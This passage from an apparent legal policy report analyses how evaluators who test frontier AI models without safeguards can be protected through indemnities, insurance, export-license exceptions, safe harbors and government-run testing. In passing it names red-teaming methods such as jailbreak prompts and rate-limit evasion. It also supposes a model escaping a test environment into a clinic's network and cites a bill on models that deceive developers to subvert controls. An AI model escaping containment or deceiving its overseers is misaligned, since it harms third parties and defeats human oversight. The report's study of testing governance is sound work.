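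The result changes if the developer promises to reimburse only what the nonprofit has already paid. The nonprofit can pay $5 million, so the developer would at first reimburse only that amount, even if its promise had no limit. The nonprofit would probably enter bankruptcy, and its creditors would argue with the developer about the rest.

Legal costs can seriously harm a tester even when it owes no damages. Suppose the nonprofit wins at trial after spending $3 million on lawyers, which is 60 percent of its annual budget. If the developer has agreed to indemnify it up to $2 million including defense costs, the nonprofit bears the other $1 million. If the developer covers defense costs outside the cap, the nonprofit pays nothing. For a small tester, having defense costs covered outside the cap may be worth more than a somewhat higher cap.

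A court might also hold both parties liable and attribute 80 percent of the fault to the nonprofit. In California, the victims could then collect all their medical bills and lost income from the developer, but not the nonprofit's share of damages for pain and suffering. If the whole $50 million loss were medical bills and lost income, the developer would pay all of it and could seek $40 million from the nonprofit. A $2 million cap on the indemnity alone might not prevent this, because the developer's right to contribution comes from the general law, not the indemnity. The nonprofit needs a cap on every claim the developer could bring against it over the test.

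### Insurance

An insurer could supply the money the nonprofit lacks. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors usually have far less capital than developers or insurers. They warn that auditors may reasonably turn down work on the riskiest systems, where outside checks are most valuable.

There is little public evidence of insurance designed for tests of models without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others have started to sell cover specifically for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy in 2025, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The danger in a weapons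 test is instead that the model performs well. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and less well for the deep uncertainties of developing frontier models.

The nonprofit might already hold several ordinary policies, but each has gaps. General liability insurance typically covers bodily injury and damage to physical property, so it may not cover wiped records. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in the insured's services, but many policies exclude bodily injury. A cyber policy may cover leaked data but exclude attacks by foreign states, so it might not pay if a government's hackers stole the nonprofit's transcripts.

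Policies also tend to exclude liability that the insured took on by contract. If the nonprofit agrees to indemnify the developer, its insurer may refuse to cover that promise, although it would cover the nonprofit's own carelessness. The nonprofit should show the draft contract to its insurer before signing.

Professional and cyber policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If someone uses a leaked protocol four years after the test and the nonprofit is sued over it, the nonprofit needs a policy in force then that still covers work done at the time of the test. A three-week job can therefore require years of premiums, which the developer could agree to pay.

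Insurers are unlikely to close the remaining gap soon, because they set prices from past losses and hardly any exist for this kind of testing. The failures of summer 2026 give them some data on escapes, but they have none on a biological attack that uses a test transcript, which would be extremely rare and expensive. For now, a developer may be able to add the nonprofit to its own policy as an additional insured. That costs less than creating a new insurance product, but it works only if the developer's policy covers testing without safeguards.

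### Government indemnity programs

When private insurers will not cover a dangerous activity that the government wants, Congress has sometimes accepted part of the risk or limited it. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, comes closest to fitting an AI test. The law lets certain federal departments, including Commerce, indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks when this would help national defense. The standard clause covers claims for death, injury and property damage that insurance does not pay. It applies even if the contractor was careless, but not if the contractor's senior officials acted willfully or in bad faith. The head of the department must personally approve the indemnity.

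The nonprofit in the example does not qualify, because it works for a private developer and has no federal contract. If CAISI hired it to test a model for biological weapons risk, the link to national defense would be plausible, and Commerce could define the hazard to include misuse of leaked outputs or an agent's escape. CAISI would need a suitable contract, not just an informal agreement to cooperate. Even then, the standard clause might not cover the clinic's purely financial losses. The indemnity also would not affect criminal or export penalties.

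A contractor cannot assume that the government will cover its legal liabilities just because the government requested the work. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two companies that had been ordered to produce the herbicide Agent Orange for the Vietnam War asked the government to reimburse what they had paid to settle veterans' claims. The Supreme Court rejected their request. It found no implied promise to indemnify them and noted that federal officials generally may not make open-ended promises to pay without authority from Congress. A tester working for CAISI should therefore get any indemnity in writing before testing begins.

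The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of sellers of anti-terrorism technology, which can include services, but does not indemnify them. Sellers apply to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department approves the technology, the seller's liability for claims arising from an act of terrorism cannot exceed the insurance that the department requires it to carry, and courts cannot award punitive damages against the seller. A separate form of approval covers technology that is still being tested.

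A company that evaluates models for weapons risk could argue that its service helps prevent terrorism. Approval would not protect it from claims over the escape into the clinic's network, because an accident is not an act of terrorism. Approval might help if terrorists used a leaked protocol, but the company would have to show that it had deployed its service to defend against or respond to such an attack. The Secretary of Homeland Security must also determine that an act of terrorism occurred. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, MGM Resorts argued that the act protected it because its security contractor had federal approval. The department had made no such determination, and the parties settled before a court ruled on the argument.

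The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offers a more ambitious model. Each operator of a large nuclear power plant buys $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. That makes about $16 billion available for victims. The money covers anyone legally liable for the accident, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator or a supplier can pay. The Energy Department gives its own nuclear contractors a similar indemnity.

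The act as written covers harm from nuclear material, so it does not fit AI testing. A model's explanation of a bomb design is not a nuclear accident, even if the test takes place at an Energy Department laboratory. Congress could create a similar pool for AI, but it would have fewer contributors. The nuclear fund spreads its cost across nearly 100 reactors. If five frontier developers had to supply $16 billion after a disaster, each would owe $3.2 billion, and the company that caused the loss might be the least able to pay.

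### Do indemnities make testers careless?

People who do not bear a loss have less reason to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. In the earlier example, a $2,000 network check removes a 5 percent chance of a $500,000 loss, so a nonprofit without an indemnity has good reason to pay for the check. If the developer covers all losses, the nonprofit saves $2,000 by skipping the check and loses nothing if the model escapes.

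A deductible, the part of a loss that the protected party pays itself, can restore the incentive to do the check. If the nonprofit pays the first D dollars, skipping the check costs it 0.05 × D on average. Doing the check makes financial sense when 0.05 × D > $2,000, so the deductible must exceed $40,000, an amount that is less than 1 percent of the nonprofit's budget. Under Public Law 85-804, the government likewise does not reimburse losses that fall within the deductible of a contractor's insurance.

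Deductibles work less well for rare disasters. Suppose a different precaution costs $20,000 and removes a 0.1 percent chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000, so the precaution is worth taking. But the nonprofit cannot lose more than the $5 million it has, so its own expected loss is only $5,000, and it has no financial reason to spend the $20,000 even without an indemnity. If the developer has promised to cover the whole loss, it faces the full $50,000 expected loss and has good reason to pay for the precaution or insist on it. An indemnity from a rich developer can therefore increase care, provided the developer can check what the nonprofit is doing.

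Checks by the developer can compromise an evaluator's independence from the company it evaluates. The parties can limit this problem by attaching conditions to the network and accounts, but not to the evaluator's questions or findings. For example, the developer might require a signed network check before each cyber run, an automatic shutdown if traffic leaves the test environment, and a report within an hour of any escape. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly argues that waivers can reinforce limits on evaluators if they protect only work within the agreed methods and scope.

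If a late form or other minor breach of its conditions cancels the indemnity, the nonprofit is protected only when it has met every condition, which is when it is least likely to need protection. The contract could instead cancel coverage only when a breach was deliberate or contributed to the loss, and raise the deductible for smaller failures. Congress addressed a similar problem in 1988 by letting the Energy Department fine its indemnified nuclear contractors for breaking safety rules. The indemnity still paid victims, but contractors could no longer leave the full cost of safety violations to the government.

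Brundage and colleagues warn about a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor is held responsible for harm. Under an indemnity, the original defendant remains liable and a second party promises to pay, so the indemnity does not create such a gap. But the promise is worthless if the second party has no money. A developer could sign its testing contracts through a small subsidiary that offers the nonprofit an unlimited indemnity it cannot pay, so the nonprofit should ask for a guarantee from the parent company.

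## Statutory safe harbors and export-license exceptions

Only a government can protect people from prosecutors, export agencies and injured third parties, because a contract cannot. A rule that provides this protection has to specify who is protected, which acts it covers, whose claims it protects against, what conditions apply, and what conduct forfeits the protection.

The example test shows how a rule can fail to protect the people it is meant to cover. A safe harbor for "AI developers" leaves out the nonprofit, and one for the nonprofit's employees may leave out a toxin specialist it hires for a week. If the rule covers only prompting the model, it does not protect the Briton who saves the reply or the engineer who uses it to retrain a filter. A promise from the Justice Department does not bind BIS, a state prosecutor or the clinic in Sacramento.

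Written authorization protects a tester earlier than a good-faith rule does. She can show it to an investigator, who will probably go no further, while a tester who has to prove her good faith afterward may wait until trial, paying a lawyer in the meantime. But a good-faith rule also protects people whom no official has approved, including critics of the company or the government. Requiring authorization in advance would leave them unprotected.

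### Rules for security research

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people doing good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the findings mainly to make that kind of system safer. The policy doesn't require researchers to register, and it doesn't protect anyone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner.

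Defendants cannot enforce the policy in court, and a later attorney general could withdraw it. It would do little for the nonprofit, because an accidental intrusion into the clinic is already hard to charge under the Act for lack of intent, and testing what a model knows about Nipah virus is not a search for a security flaw.

Copyright law produced a different kind of protection in 2024. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. AI researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption, and the Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of protecting AI research. The Librarian of Congress denied the petition, partly because the office had concluded that common red-teaming methods do not violate the section, according to Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for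 Cybersecurity Policy. Those methods are jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

A finding that the law does not apply can be more useful than an exemption because it has no conditions, but this one covers only the techniques the office considered. Geiger and Chopra warn that researchers who break encryption to study a model for reasons other than security may still violate the section, and that other hacking laws still apply. A commissioned tester hardly needs the decision, because the developer has already given the tester access. The decision mostly helps uninvited researchers. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to create a safe harbor for research on generative AI platforms, which would also mostly help them.

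The Center for Cybersecurity Policy article also cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which broadly shielded organizations from liability when they shared information for cybersecurity purposes. That protection expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November. If a testing safe harbor also had an expiration date, the nonprofit would want the text to specify that work done before a lapse stays protected.

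### Britain's defense for testing image models

The hacking policy and the copyright decision both concern researchers' access to a system. Biology testers worry more about the system's output, a problem Britain has addressed directly for child sexual abuse imagery.

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. Possessing such an image is a separate offense. A company that prompted its image model to see whether it would produce such an image could therefore commit a crime if the model did. The act has a defense for people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but it is doubtful that this covers routine product testing. The government believed that the risk of prosecution kept developers from testing their models for this material.

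In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let designated bodies carry out such tests. It named AI developers and child-safety organizations such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates. The plan also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said it would bring together experts to design safeguards against leaks and to protect testers' wellbeing.

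This safe harbor is the closest precedent for weapons testing because it lifts a criminal ban on the output itself. An authorized tester may cause the model to produce output the law forbids, since that is the only direct way to learn whether the model can. The safe harbor protects government-designated testers from criminal charges over the images, but not from civil suits. It does not protect anyone who lacks a designation or keeps images for another purpose. A developer should have the designation and its terms before testing begins.

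A similar rule for weapons information would help the Briton in the example. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act, she has to rely on a reasonable excuse, which she would raise only after the police had taken an interest. An authorization would settle her legal position before the test began. The rule would help less in the United States, because most federal weapons offenses already require a guilty purpose or knowledge of someone else's. A US version would matter most for Restricted Data about nuclear weapons, where good intentions give the least protection.

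To cover weapons information, the British design would also need stricter limits on who can read a model's replies, which matter more here than limits on how long the replies are stored. A biologist who has read a working protocol still knows it after the file is deleted, whereas a tester who deletes an abusive image cannot recreate it from memory.

OpenAI has asked for an American equivalent. In the company's October 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane proposed that the Justice Department give "responsible AI companies" immunity for legitimate child-safety tests. The tests would require strict containment and protocols cleared by the department's child-exploitation section or by a reputable body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Federal law now gives people who possess child sexual abuse images only a narrow defense, for fewer than three images that they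 promptly destroy or report. Lehane's request has well-defined conditions, but like the hacking policy, a promise from the department would not bind the states, and a later administration could end it. The request also refers to companies, so the department would need to name outside testers separately.

### OpenAI's request for general authorizations

Lehane's submission answered a White House request for comments on federal rules that hold back AI. He asked BIS and DDTC either to issue "general authorizations" for the exports and deemed exports that AI safety work involves, or to confirm that companies do not need any. The request covers work on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, among other sensitive subjects. The aim is to let US companies test with "vetted personnel" without a long licensing process.

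One half of that request, a confirmation that no authorization is necessary, would be an interpretation of existing law, like the Copyright Office's finding, and anyone doing the same kind of work could rely on it. But it would be hard to reconcile with the regulations, which plainly require a license to show the South African an unpublished production method for Nipah virus and make no exception for a good purpose. With the other half, a general authorization, the agencies would accept that the rule applies and grant permission in advance. This is the sounder legal route, and it lets the agencies attach conditions.

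Lehane suggests almost no conditions. The submission does not specify who would vet the personnel, what standard they would apply, where testers could keep the results, or whether the agencies could inspect them. A short policy letter need not contain draft regulations, but whether the authorization is safe to grant depends on these details. The request is also broad. "Safety work" appears to include repairing a model's safeguards as well as testing them, so the engineers who retrain a filter could read the replies it should have blocked.

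Even if both agencies agreed to the request, its nuclear part would be inadequate, because neither agency can waive the Energy Department's Part 810 regulations or the law on Restricted Data. The request also omits the separate EAR rule against US persons supporting weapons work.

### Guidance, a license exception and an ITAR exemption

Bloomfield and colleagues published a more detailed plan five weeks later. It starts with guidance, which needs no change to the regulations. BIS and DDTC would state that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security and explain which licenses suit them, including long-term licenses. They would also promise to decide evaluation-related applications within a fixed time, and confirm that a genuine evaluation needs no license under the US-person rule.

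That last statement would be easy to issue and would immediately remove a doubt facing every tester in the United States. It rests on what is already the better reading of the rule. The promise of fast decisions would help the South African only if the deadline were much shorter than a month or the developer applied well before the test.

The second step is a license exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. Approved organizations could then test models and work on repairs with foreign specialists without applying for a separate license for each specialist. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest requiring that the specialists come from specified low-risk jurisdictions and that the organization have biosecurity procedures, screen its staff, keep records of the evaluation for the government to review, and undergo periodic audits. They want the agencies to deal with chemical,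 radiological and nuclear testing at the same time, because developers usually test for all of these together.

Existing multiyear licenses have to name each foreign party. The exception's main improvement is that it would cover an approved organization, so the nonprofit could hire a Canadian toxin specialist, screen her, and put her to work the same week. Approval might take as long as getting a license, but the nonprofit would wait once instead of before every test.

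The plan doesn't specify who qualifies for approval. If BIS expects a full-time compliance officer and a secure facility, a five-person nonprofit may not qualify, though large contractors will. The nonprofit could instead work under the developer's approval, using the developer's premises and records. That would be quicker, but the tester's legal right to do the work would then depend on the company it is assessing.

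BIS could adopt its half quickly, because Congress has exempted most export rulemaking from the usual duty to consult the public first, and BIS often issues rules that take effect at once. DDTC would face an extra obstacle under the Arms Export Control Act, which lets the President exempt a whole country from arms licensing only after a binding agreement with that country, apart from special provisions for Canada, the UK and Australia. An exemption for biosecurity testing would be easier to defend legally if DDTC defined it by the activity and the approved organization, and used nationality only as a further limit.

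### The example team under both plans

Suppose the nonprofit meets every condition in both plans. The US citizen and the Brazilian need no license to read either reply, so the table leaves them out. It also omits the Nipah reply for the Canadian and the Briton, who are already allowed to read it.

| Tester and reply | Today | License exception and ITAR exemption | General authorizations |
|---|---|---|---|
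| South African, Nipah production method | BIS license | No license, but only if South Africa counts as low-risk | No license once vetted |
| South African, military use of a biological agent | DDTC approval | No approval, but only if South Africa counts as low-risk | No approval once vetted |
| Canadian, military use of a biological agent | DDTC approval | No approval | No approval once vetted |
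| Briton, military use of a biological agent | DDTC approval | No approval | No approval once vetted |

The value of the EAR exception therefore depends mostly on which jurisdictions are listed as low-risk. Members of the Australia Group, the obvious list to copy, can already receive most information on pathogens without a license, so an exception limited to them would add little beyond covering the two toxins that need a license everywhere. It would not help the South African team member, the only one who needs help with the Nipah reply.

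BIS has a precedent for a wider list. When it created Strategic Trade Authorization in 2011, it put South Africa in a second tier of countries that could use the exception for a narrower range of goods. A testing exception could work the same way, with stricter screening for specialists from the second tier. BIS could instead exclude specialists from countries under US arms embargoes and assess all others individually. That would fit the purpose better, because the danger comes from what a person might do with the information, and nationality is weak evidence of that.

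Of the two changes, the ITAR exemption would help this team more, because it would let the Canadian and the Briton read to the end of a conversation that drifts from growing anthrax to weaponizing it. DDTC also has more reason to resist it, since its existing exemptions for these close allies deliberately exclude biological agents. If the agencies agreed only to the ITAR exemption, the South African would have to rely on an ordinary license.

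OpenAI's version covers everyone in the table because it has no nationality limit, but it leaves the hard decision to whoever defines "vetted". An agency would probably define the term with conditions much like those Bloomfield and colleagues list, and the two plans would then differ very little.

Neither plan changes the legal consequences when a test goes wrong. The patients can still sue if the model escapes into the clinic's network, and a British prosecutor can still apply section 58 to the Briton's transcripts.

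### A later order against the model

Both plans predate Commerce's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their exception for sensitive information that changes hands during a test, so it would cover the Nipah reply but not clearly cover logging in. Lehane's wording, "exports" related to safety work, is broad enough to include access to the model itself.

Even a broad exception might not protect testers from such an order. The EAR lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any license exception without notice. Commerce also based the June order partly on the rules about military-intelligence users, and ordinary license exceptions generally do not override such end-use rules unless the rules allow it. BIS could therefore grant an exception and still close the three foreign testers' accounts days later.

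Better drafting could reduce the problem. The exception could provide that an order restricting a model does not cover approved safety testing unless the order expressly includes it. Officials could still stop a test by including it, but a developer that received an order without such a term could let testing continue. Commerce has shown that it can draft such terms. Its June 26 letter restored access to Mythos 5 for approved partners' foreign employees while keeping the wider restriction in place.

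Congress could go further by limiting the power itself. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes such a limit in the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI developers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and a renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No federal body could restrict a frontier model on those grounds by any other means.

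This would have given Anthropic a procedure that the export letter lacked, but it would not clearly have prevented the letter. Commerce could have replied that it was acting on grounds of foreign military intelligence and emerging technology, not imminent catastrophe. The bill's own orders could also be harsher on testers than an export letter. An export letter does not restrict US persons, whereas an order to suspend all use of a model would stop the US citizen and the Brazilian too. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The summary describes no exception for people investigating the danger that prompted the order, whom the government would most need at that point.

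### What the 2026 bills say about testers

Members of Congress have since revised the FRONTIER Act and proposed the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would make outside or government testing a regular part of federal oversight. None would protect testers from being sued, as the bills are described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts both rely on private bodies called independent verification organizations to assess developers. MONITOR would also require government approval before developers could release advanced models. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Department would license these organizations, and the largest developers would have to give them unredacted material at any time. An organization could hire the nonprofit for a specialized part of the work but would remain fully responsible for it. The organization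 would owe that responsibility to the regulator, so the clinic could still sue the nonprofit. FRONTIER would also require developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, with a small allowance for testing, since deception inside a designed evaluation would not count as an incident.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would set a federal minimum and let states adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues add that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

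Under that rule, the clinic could claim from the developer even though the nonprofit had left the network open. The nonprofit would also benefit, because a victim who can collect from a rich company has less reason to pursue a small nonprofit. But the developer would want to recover its money from whoever made the mistake, and whether it could would depend on the testing contract. Developers would also have a strong reason to watch their testers more closely.

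Other proposals would also increase developers' exposure. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability on frontier developers and void contracts that force others to indemnify them. A developer could no longer make a nonprofit tester cover its losses, but its own promise to cover the tester would apparently survive, since the ban applies only to indemnifying developers. This would leave a small tester better off than most contracts would.

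The SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025, would instead relax existing law. *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump* reports that companies could apply for temporary relief from federal laws that limit the testing of new AI products. Applicants would describe the known risks and how they would reduce them, and each agency would weigh the application. The process closely resembles applying for an export license and could be just as slow.

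OpenAI's position has shifted. In October 2025, Lehane urged the White House to work with Congress on liability protections for companies that partner with CAISI, including federal preemption of state laws on frontier model safety. Such preemption would not stop the clinic's patients from suing for ordinary negligence, because negligence law is not specific to frontier AI. It might remove AI-specific provisions such as California's ban on the defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

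By June 2026, OpenAI was proposing less protection from liability than before. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) still calls for preemption once a federal framework exists, but adds that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". It also proposes that companies stay free to share models with trusted outside evaluators before or during a government review, which would keep CAISI from becoming the only permitted tester. This would not by itself let a foreign evaluator read an export-controlled reply, because permission to share a model during a review does not waive export-license requirements.

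Khan (2026) calls the blueprint's line on safe harbors "a stance rather than a standard" in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan asks who could sue, what standard of care would apply, and whether following the framework would provide a safe harbor or only evidence of due care. In the clinic's case, if the nonprofit had followed an approved network checklist, a safe harbor would end the lawsuit. If the checklist were only evidence of due care, the nonprofit could show it to a jury, which could still find that a careful tester would have done more.

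### Careless testers, false testers and weaker safeguards

Immunity from civil claims would create a worse moral hazard than an indemnity can, because the victims would bear the loss. LawAI, a legal research organization, told Congress that liability compensates victims and drives safety innovation, and a broad immunity would sacrifice both.

The objection is much weaker against an export exception. Civil export penalties do not depend on carelessness, so even a careful nonprofit can be liable. The exception would protect the nonprofit only if it screened staff, stored records properly and passed audits. If it left the Nipah method where unscreened foreign staff could read it, it would lose that protection and face the ordinary penalty. The exception would therefore give the nonprofit a reason to take care that the present rule does not provide.

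If Congress wanted to shield testers from civil suits, it would need another way to pay victims. It created one for vaccines in 1986, when it sent most injury claims to a no-fault program, now funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. That program works because doctors give millions of doses a year and injuries are rare but predictable in number. Frontier testing has few participants, and its worst losses might never occur or might exceed any fund. A simpler solution is for the developer to indemnify testers while victims keep their right to sue.

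A second worry is that dishonest people will call themselves testers. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, took the data of more than 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019 and used other companies' servers to mine cryptocurrency. Her lawyers argued that she was an ethical hacker, but a jury convicted her in June 2022, a month after the Justice Department announced its policy on good-faith research. The case suggests that courts can tell a researcher from a thief when there is evidence of what the thief did.

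A court's verdict comes too late if someone has already stolen a method for making a pathogen. Weapons testing therefore needs approval in advance, as in the British scheme, rather than a rule based on good faith alone. Screening will miss some people, but it should be compared with current law, which lets the US citizen read both replies without any government background check and requires approval for the Canadian to read one of them, however trustworthy she is. An exception that required the nonprofit to screen the whole team would catch some dangerous Americans whom export law does not now screen.

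Advance approval carries a risk of favoritism, because an agency could approve testers who please the administration or the large developers and exclude their critics. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and written reasons for refusals would make this harder. For a related purpose, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) propose in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* that CAISI write biosecurity standards after public comment and that an existing federal laboratory accreditation program accredit private evaluators. This mechanism would also suit the export exception. BIS could treat accreditation as proof that an organization qualifies, so that export officials would not have to judge scientific competence themselves.

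The third objection is that protection from liability removes a reason to build safeguards. It applies most strongly to bills that shield released products. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a bill that would give developers a conditional liability shield in return for disclosures about their models. A California bill, SB 813, would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a private body had certified it. Hopkins and colleagues support liability protection for companies that reduce biological risks, but they oppose that design because developers would shop for the most lenient certifier. A LawAI commentary argues more broadly that compliance-based rules lead developers to ask which boxes to check when they should be asking how to make their systems safe.

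A safe harbor for testing can avoid most of this by covering only the test. It would protect the transfer of a model without safeguards to approved people for a fixed period, along with the repairs that follow. Once the developer releases the model publicly, ordinary law would apply in full, including export liability for the model's outputs to foreign users. The developer could then look for dangers lawfully and cheaply, but would still be liable if it ignored what it found.

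The test report is a harder case, but the better rule is to let victims use it in court. Suppose the report warns that the model helps novices make a toxin, the developer releases the model anyway, and someone is poisoned. A safe harbor that kept the report out of court would protect the conduct that liability should deter. A developer worried about lawsuits may prefer not to commission a report that plaintiffs can always use. But a developer that fixed the problem can cite the report as evidence of care, and one that avoided testing will have to explain that choice to a jury.

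## Testing run by or inside government

A government can offer testers things that no private contract can, including security clearances and protection from some lawsuits. How much a government-run test reduces the legal problems with an unmitigated model depends largely on who employs the testers.

Federal employees may do the testing, as CAISI's staff do. An agency may also hire a contractor, or let private testers do their own work in a government building with locked rooms and a closed network. These arrangements are easy to confuse. For example, most of the scientists at the Los Alamos and Livermore nuclear weapons laboratories are contractor employees, because the Energy Department owns the laboratories but private organizations run them.

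If CAISI lent the five-person team in the example a secure room for three weeks and the Briton flew in from London, the team would be private testers in a government building. The nonprofit would still employ all five, and the developer would still commission the work.

| Legal question | Federal employees | Contractors testing for an agency | Private team in a government building |
|---|---|---|---|
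| Who can read export-controlled answers without a license? | US persons, which nearly all federal employees are | US persons, and some foreign staff if the agency's contract brings them within an exception | The US citizen and the Brazilian, plus anyone whose country needs no license |
| Who can see Restricted Data? | Cleared staff who need it for their work | Cleared staff who need it for their work | The US citizen, if cleared |
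| Whom can victims sue if a tester is careless? | The United States, within limits | The contractor, unless it was following valid instructions | The nonprofit and the tester |
| Can victims still sue the developer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Showing controlled answers to US officials

A developer needs no license to show a controlled answer to a US citizen who works for CAISI in the United States, even the answer about adapting a biological agent for military use. Most federal jobs are open only to citizens, so the developer has little screening to do. It should still ask who will see the answer, because NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also hosts foreign guest researchers, and showing it to one of them could be a deemed export even in a federal building.

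At a government site, the nonprofit's South African tester still needs a license for the unpublished Nipah method, and all three foreign testers still need DDTC approval for the military reply. They may also find it harder to get in, since Energy Department laboratories, for example, vet foreign visitors in advance.

If the agency runs a copy of the model on its own computers, the developer no longer sends each reply, which can change who is responsible for a release. An official who then shows the Nipah method to the South African has made that release, although the developer could share responsibility if it helped arrange the session. The agency may also be able to send some findings to AISI under arrangements between the two governments that a private developer could not use alone.

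### Cleared nuclear testing

Government hosting makes the most legal difference when tests involve nuclear weapons. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, so a private team cannot lawfully arrange its own access. The Energy Department can clear people to receive the data and approve computers to hold it. A tester needs a clearance and a work-related reason to see the particular information. If a model's output then contains an undisclosed detail of a bomb design, the people who see it have government authorization to do so.

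In August 2025, Anthropic described a safeguard that also came out of the Energy Department's top-secret tests of Claude. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal and ran the tests, wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying nuclear conversation from a harmless one. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic's staff, and the company used it to build a filter that classified conversations with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests.

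This lets the developer's engineers repair the model from a description of what to block, even though most of them cannot read the dangerous answers from a classified test. However, a filter that performs well on prepared conversations may miss a question that an expert would recognize as dangerous, and uncleared engineers cannot examine the secret transcripts to find out why.

Clearance rules are stricter than export rules. Clearances normally require US citizenship, so the Brazilian, whom export law treats like an American, could not join the nuclear part of the test. The US citizen could join with a clearance, but getting a new one often takes months. Neither could take a classified transcript back to the nonprofit's office.

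Authorization also covers only the test, so it does not protect a developer that releases the model without fixing it and lets the public get the same answer.

### Lawsuits over a government test

If a CAISI employee carelessly lets a model escape into the Sacramento clinic's network, the clinic and its patients would have to claim against the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. They must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and give it six months to respond. If they then sue, a judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

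Since 1988, victims have not been able to sue federal employees personally for negligence in the course of their work. This protects a tester better than an indemnity does. The protection holds even when the Federal Tort Claims Act also bars a claim against the government. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court applied it to an Army doctor accused of negligence at a hospital in Italy, although the act doesn't allow claims against the government for injuries abroad. If a CAISI employee negligently damaged a server in Germany, the owner might therefore be unable to sue either CAISI or the employee in a US court.

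Contractors do not get this immunity. In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), the Supreme Court held that federal money and federal rules do not make a private body a government agency unless the government supervises its daily work. Under *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), a contractor does have a defense if it did what the government validly told it to do. The Court confirmed in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) that this defense fails if the contractor ignored its instructions. A contractor would therefore have a good argument if it left the network open because CAISI ordered it to, but not if it forgot to close it.

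The nonprofit would have neither protection, because it is using CAISI's room for its own project. Some individuals might be an exception, since the act counts people who act for an agency in an official capacity as employees, even if they are temporary or unpaid. A toxin specialist on loan to CAISI and working under its supervision might qualify. If CAISI's own technicians had misconfigured the network, the clinic could blame them for the error and the nonprofit for not checking.

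The developer has no immunity either. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over product designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The defense fits a helicopter built to military order better than a commercial model lent for testing. It might help with a change that CAISI specified, such as switching off a particular filter, if the developer had disclosed any earlier escapes.

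Secrecy can also hamper a lawsuit. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash sought the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it. If a test took place on classified systems, the clinic might be unable to obtain the logs of what went wrong, and the developer might be unable to use them in its defense.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, does not prohibit lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency, but CAISI is neither an intelligence agency nor a law enforcement agency. CAISI's testers would therefore rely, like everyone else, on the fact that an accidental intrusion lacks criminal intent.

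### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and has since renegotiated those terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Meta had still not signed in late June, when the White House was publicly pressing it to do so, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

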